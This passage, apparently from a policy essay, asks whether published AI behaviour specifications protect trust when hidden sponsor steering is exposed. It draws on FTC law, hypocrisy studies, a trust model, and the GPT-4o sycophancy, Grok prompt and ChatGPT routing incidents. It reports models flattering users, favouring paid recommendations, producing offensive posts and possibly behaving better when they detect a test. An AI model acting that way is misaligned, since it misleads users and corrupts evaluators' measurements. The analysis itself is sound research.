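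A test is also less informative if the model behaves better when it detects the test, as Honey allegedly did. OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when they seem to be in a simulation, partly so that measurements of their behaviour remain valid. But this instruction is part of the Spec, so a model that departs from the Spec may not follow it either.

Inside access could solve some of these problems. An evaluator who can read system messages, training data and internal discussions can tell deliberate steering from an accident, which nobody can do from the answers alone. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

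In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Some limits on what a report can disclose are reasonable, since it could otherwise reveal security weaknesses or users' private conversations. But limits could also conceal what users most want to know. A contract with an advertiser is confidential business information, and it might be the best evidence that a recommendation was paid for. Delays in publication also matter, because people keep following the advice in the meantime. A report's usefulness to users depends largely on whether evaluators can at least say that they removed something important, and on whether the agreed scope includes ordinary shopping and health advice as well as catastrophic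 risks.

### Can regulators enforce a published promise?

In the United States, a company's voluntary promise can become binding in practice because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

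The agency has applied this reasoning for years to companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled one such case in 2012 by accepting an FTC order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. This sequence is typical because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement but can seek penalties once the company breaks an order.

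A behaviour specification is harder to enforce than a privacy policy, which makes factual claims that can be false, such as "We do not sell your data". "The assistant should not flatter users", followed by an admission that current models don't fully comply, is a much weaker promise. If ChatGPT flatters someone, OpenAI can reply that it never claimed the model would always comply. The statements in Claude's constitution about what Claude should value would be even harder to prove false.

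Promises about the company's own conduct are a better basis for a case. OpenAI has committed not to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. It also states that its public Spec may omit some details but is "fully consistent" with the behaviour OpenAI intends. A secret instruction to favour an advertiser would contradict both statements, regardless of how well the model followed it. The FTC can demand internal documents, so it could find such an instruction even if no user had noticed its effect.

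The company might respond that hardly any customers had read the Spec, so it couldn't have affected their choices. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but that presumption developed mainly around advertisements, and it is less certain how a court would treat a long technical document. The case against the company would be stronger if it had repeated the promise in its marketing or inside the app.

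Some hidden steering may be illegal even if the company never promised to avoid it. If a shop pays for a recommendation and the assistant presents it as neutral, leaving out the payment can itself be deceptive. This matters most for the businesses that OpenAI gives so much freedom, because the law applies to them even if they have published no rules for their chatbots.

Individual users can't sue under the federal law that the FTC enforces. Many states' consumer protection laws let them sue, but like Honey's customers, they may struggle to show what the steering cost them.

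## Do published specifications prevent the backlash?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a published specification changes users' trust after an exposure. The closest evidence comes from research on hypocrisy, certificates and how many people read a company's terms. It suggests that a specification does little for a company's standing with ordinary users, who mostly don't know it exists, and may hurt that standing if they first hear of it because the company broke it. Critics and journalists have found these texts more useful, because they can hold a company to what it published.

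### How a promise could help

A specification could prevent a backlash by preventing the steering. A company that has published a rule against selling recommendations has more to lose by selling them, and an employee told to sell them can point to the rule.

Newer models seem to follow the published rules more closely. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, which tested seven models against each specification, found that violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Violations of OpenAI's Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers couldn't tell whether the declines came from training on the rules, better training in general or models detecting that they were being tested. The rates are also weak evidence on whether published rules deter hidden steering, since a company could steer people through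 the software around the model.

A specification might also give users accurate expectations. Someone who knows that OpenAI lets businesses give its models a point of view won't be shocked when a travel site's assistant prefers one airline. But a company has the least reason to advertise the surprising parts of its specification, and the rest may tell people little. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and found that they already largely agreed with the Model Spec.

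Accurate expectations can also reduce trust early on. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people who had seen live warnings were better prepared for the truth about the chatbot, but they were no more forgiving than the others.

A published rule can also make a lapse look more like an error than a plan. *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, by Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, describes two ways people come to see a firm as hypocritical, through deceptive practices or through behaviour that is merely inconsistent. A company would much rather defend itself against a charge of inconsistency than one of deception.

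Some evidence suggests that past good conduct protects a firm in this way. In two experiments, *Corporate social responsibility and hypocrisy* found that people thought more warmly of a firm after misconduct if it had a strong record on social responsibility. They also suspected an ulterior motive less and were more willing to shop there. However, these effects appeared only among people with strong beliefs about corporate responsibility, and the experiments tested a record of conduct, which is more than a promise.

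Investors seem to value promises too. *Data Privacy Is a Growth Strategy* (Moffett, Chisam and colleagues, 2026) studied 360 company announcements of new or improved privacy practices over 14 years. Investors consistently rewarded these announcements, especially at companies that had suffered a data breach. But they may have expected fewer lawsuits, so the share price gains don't show that customers trusted these companies more.

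Finally, a published rule gives critics and the company a common standard. Without one, a critic of a flattering assistant first has to argue that flattery is bad, and the company can answer that users like it.

### Hardly anyone reads the text

Most of these benefits depend on users knowing what the company promised. In 2014 Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen reported on 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

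People don't read much more when the text is right in front of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, although reading it properly would have taken about half an hour. The terms of service contained alarming clauses, including one requiring their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed them.

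If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users opened the Model Spec as often as those shoppers opened a licence, one or two million people would have seen it. The true share could be lower, because signing up doesn't take users past the Spec, or higher, because a document about how an AI should behave is more interesting than a licence.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 users about system prompts and found that they overwhelmingly said they wanted transparency. The students in the sign-up experiment might well have said the same about privacy policies. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that trust in chatbots depends less on transparency than on humanlike language, confident and consistent answers, and convenience. A specification doesn't increase the trust of a user who trusts an assistant for those reasons, so it gives them no extra trust to offset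 the loss when hidden steering is exposed.

People who do hear of a promise may not believe it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the AI experts in the survey, who are more likely to have read a specification, the figure was 55%.

A published specification that few people read can still matter if one of those readers is a journalist. But most users will then learn of the company's promise from a news story about the company breaking it.

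### Why a broken promise can be worse than silence

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites because their moral talk falsely signals good conduct. They tested this in five online studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

In the first study, 619 people read four stories about possible wrongdoing, such as a runner taking banned drugs or a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. Condemnation therefore works best as a signal when people can't check the speaker's behaviour, and users of an AI assistant usually can't. The second study found that condemning a wrong did more for a person's reputation than saying "I don't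 do that".

In the next study, participants judged someone who illegally downloaded music and condemned the practice more harshly than someone who downloaded it and flatly denied doing so. In the fourth study, they judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. But in the last study, admitting to an unrelated but equally serious wrong didn't soften participants' judgement.

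OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec resembles that kind of honest hypocrisy, and could protect the company if its models were caught flattering users. It would probably protect the company less if someone found that it had sold recommendations, because the admission covers only flaws in training.

A specification is also closer to saying "I don't do that" than to condemning others, so the harshest result may not apply to it. That result applies better to Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign about advertising in ChatGPT. If Claude turned out to favour sponsors, people would probably think of those advertisements well before they thought of the constitution. All five studies were about individuals, though, and users may expect less sincerity from a company.

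Research on companies supports the same conclusion. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) ran three studies on firms whose conduct contradicted their statements about social responsibility. In the first, some participants read the firm's statement before learning of its conduct, and others read it afterwards. People saw more hypocrisy when the statement came first, which also worsened their beliefs about the firm's responsibility and their attitude towards it. Statements about responsibility could therefore be counterproductive. A company takes this risk when it publishes a specification before any scandal. xAI took less of this risk because it published Grok's prompts after the May 2025 affair.

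The second study found that varying how abstract the policy statement was could reduce the risk of making it before the conduct. A company that wants to avoid charges of hypocrisy may therefore choose words that are hard to check. The third study tested "inoculation", which in persuasion research means preparing people for a criticism by first presenting a weakened form of it. Inoculation reduced perceived hypocrisy whether the firm's statement came before or after the conduct.

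*Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* found across six studies that people who received conflicting information from a firm and from the news accused the firm of hypocrisy in social media posts, which then reached other customers. Someone who has never read a specification can pick up the accusation this way.

### How much protection is left after an exposure

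We can combine these effects using the earlier model of a reasonable user. Without a published rule, a user who put the chance of bias at 10% raised it to about 74% after an exposure. Suppose a published rule lowers the starting estimate to 2%. Out of 1,000 advisors with such a rule, 20 are biased, and 10 of those are exposed. About 20 of the 980 honest ones also face a damaging story. So 10 of the roughly 30 advisors in the news are biased, and the user's estimate rises only to about 34%.

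If the promise also makes an innocent explanation less believable, most of the cushion disappears. A company that wrote a rule against selling recommendations should have been checking for violations, so an honest company's chance of facing such a story might fall from 0.02 to 0.005. Only about 5 honest advisors would then be in the news alongside the 10 biased ones, raising the estimated chance that an advisor in the news is biased to about 67%.

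The table also shows the highest switching cost at which the user should still leave, using the same values for advice and future use as the earlier example.

| What the user believes | Chance of bias before | Chance that an honest advisor faces such a story | Chance of bias after | Leave if switching costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company made no promise | 10% | 0.02 | 74% | 12 |
| The promise is probably sincere | 2% | 0.02 | 34% | About 0 |
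| The promise is probably sincere, and a lapse is hard to excuse | 2% | 0.005 | 67% | 10 |
| The promise is probably sincere, and honest companies often slip | 2% | 0.04 | 20% | Never |
| The promise earns no credit, and a lapse is hard to excuse | 10% | 0.005 | 92% | 18 |

The two sides disagree mainly about the figure in the third column. A detailed rulebook gives critics more chances to catch honest companies in small violations, which would raise the figure and make each story less damning. But conduct is harder to explain innocently the more deliberate it looks, which would lower the figure. If it falls below about 0.0037, the company would have done better to say nothing.

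The last row may describe many real users, because someone who learns of the promise from a headline about its breach may count the breach but give the promise no credit. A consistent person would give the promise the same credit no matter when they heard of it, and would end up at 67%.

A drop from 10% to 2% is also an optimistic assumption. Unless publishing the rule changes how companies behave, the drop is justified only if honest companies are more than five times as likely to publish one as biased companies are. Promises are easy to write. If biased companies are half as likely as honest ones to publish a rule, the starting estimate falls only to about 5%. An exposure then raises it to 58% if lapses are as excusable as before, and to 85% if they are less excusable, which is higher than if the company had published nothing.

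### Three incidents

The flattering version of GPT-4o is the best case for specifications, because OpenAI's Model Spec told the model not to be sycophantic and critics quickly cited it. The day before the company withdrew the update, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec had "an entire section" on the subject. He was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted.

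Adler accused OpenAI of failing to control its model and didn't suggest that it had secretly wanted flattery. Supporters of specifications would expect this. The specification shifted the criticism from OpenAI's motives to its competence, but that is still damaging, because competence matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to rely on the product.

The Spec probably didn't speed up the rollback, since users were complaining loudly and OpenAI's monitoring had already shown a problem, but it did influence the later fixes. In its longer account, OpenAI wrote that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that strong tests had to back them. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch and to announce even subtle updates.

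Outsiders couldn't confirm much of this. Three months later, four former technology officials from US federal agencies cited the Spec in criticizing OpenAI in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). They noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged independent verification. They also asked how OpenAI had told users that the advice they received might have been unsafe.

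Grok allows a rough comparison, because xAI published the assistant's prompts only after the May 2025 affair. Before that, users had to infer hidden instructions from strange answers, but in July journalists could read them. PolitiFact relays a report by The Verge that xAI had updated the public instructions over a holiday weekend, telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. In another Fortune (2025) article, the programmer Lucas Hansen, who co-founded an AI education nonprofit, connected these changes to Grok's rightward tilt.

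According to The Decoder, The New York Times then found that xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers further right on more than half of the newspaper's questions by 11 July, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

Publishing the prompts didn't prevent an outcry. On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company later apologised, removed the code it blamed and published a new prompt. The July posts were much more offensive than those in May, so comparing the size of the two reactions can't show whether publication softened the second.

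The published prompts also left out an instruction that xAI partly blamed for the posts. The instruction said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison couldn't find that line in the history of the published prompts, and recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically instead of by hand.

Publishing Grok's prompt did let people see how xAI corrected it. Neumann and colleagues reproduce one week of edits to one version of the prompt. xAI deleted the sentence about politically incorrect claims on 9 July and added a similar one three days later. On 15 July, after users had noticed the searches for Elon Musk's opinions, xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis. A company with private prompts could have announced the deletion without disclosing the reversal.

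Publishing specifications is useful only if companies keep doing it. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the system prompts for its chat product, although xAI still had a public collection of Grok prompts that September. Only xAI can say for certain whether those match the prompts in use.

The Spec seems to have played little part in the third incident, the unannounced routing of emotional conversations in ChatGPT. Subscribers apparently complained without citing it, and it would have given them little to cite, since the routing happened outside the model. The most relevant promise was OpenAI's from May to announce even subtle updates, and OpenAI could reply that it had kept that promise with its earlier blog post.

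OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update, but it explained the routing system and left it in place. A rule seems to help critics most when it includes a sentence that plainly describes what went wrong. Critics of the update had "Don't be sycophantic", but no sentence that short covered the routing.

### Would an independent check protect trust better?

A promise should be more believable if someone outside the company has checked it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of a chatbot's purpose depends on what the company chooses to report, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and auditable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research from several industries in which auditing made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone. It also cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation of AI to both companies' self-assessment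 and direct government testing.

But people who approve of audits don't necessarily rely on them. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. Some had an automated adviser with no credentials. Others read that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser as unbiased, or that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their preferences into account. Another group had a certified human adviser.

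The credentials had almost no effect on trust. People with the mathematically verified adviser did invest more (a median of €65,000 against €50,000), but the researchers present this only as a descriptive difference. If the difference is real, verification can change how much people rely on an adviser without changing how much they say they trust it. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed then affected trust much more than any credential did. An exposure is also news of a failure, so a certificate may do little to protect trust in a company's adviser after one.

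A favourable audit could still protect the company in other ways, though it would not help the user who received the steered advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that such an audit could help the company in a lawsuit by showing that it had followed good practice.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test all this by giving people an assistant for long enough to form habits. Volunteers would use it for eight weeks for shopping and everyday questions, with a rival assistant available in the same app. As in the sponsored-book experiment, they would agree beforehand to a study that may involve deception. The assistant would slightly favour certain products, which the researchers would choose at random from equally good ones so that following its advice would do little harm.

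A third of the volunteers see no specification, a third read a one-page promise that the assistant will never favour sponsors, and a third read the same page with a report from an outside evaluator. To keep that report truthful, the evaluator could test the model before the researchers add the sponsor's instructions. A real audit might miss steering in the same way. After four weeks, half of each group read a short news article that reveals the favouritism. For the remaining four weeks, the researchers record how often people open each assistant, what they ask it and how often they take its first recommendation.

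The study needs people who never see the article, because they show whether the promise raised use in the first place. Suppose that 80% of them are still using the assistant in the final week, with or without a specification, and that among people who read the article, 60% are still using it without a specification and 70% with one. The specification would then have reduced the drop in use from 20 points to 10. The researchers would need about 600 people in each of the six groups, or 3,600 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that 10-point reduction.

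They should also ask separately about competence, honesty and good intentions, since a broken promise may make people doubt the company's honesty while they still find the assistant useful. A question about AI assistants in general, like the one Smith and colleagues used, would measure spillover. People in the group with the evaluator's report might also lose trust in evaluators.

Requiring everyone to read the specification would exaggerate its effect. An extra group could receive only a link to it, as real users do, and the researchers could count how many open it. They could also vary whether the article mentions the broken promise. If the specification keeps people using the assistant when the article omits the promise but leads them to stop when the article mentions it, whether a specification protects a company would depend mostly on whether reporters had read it.
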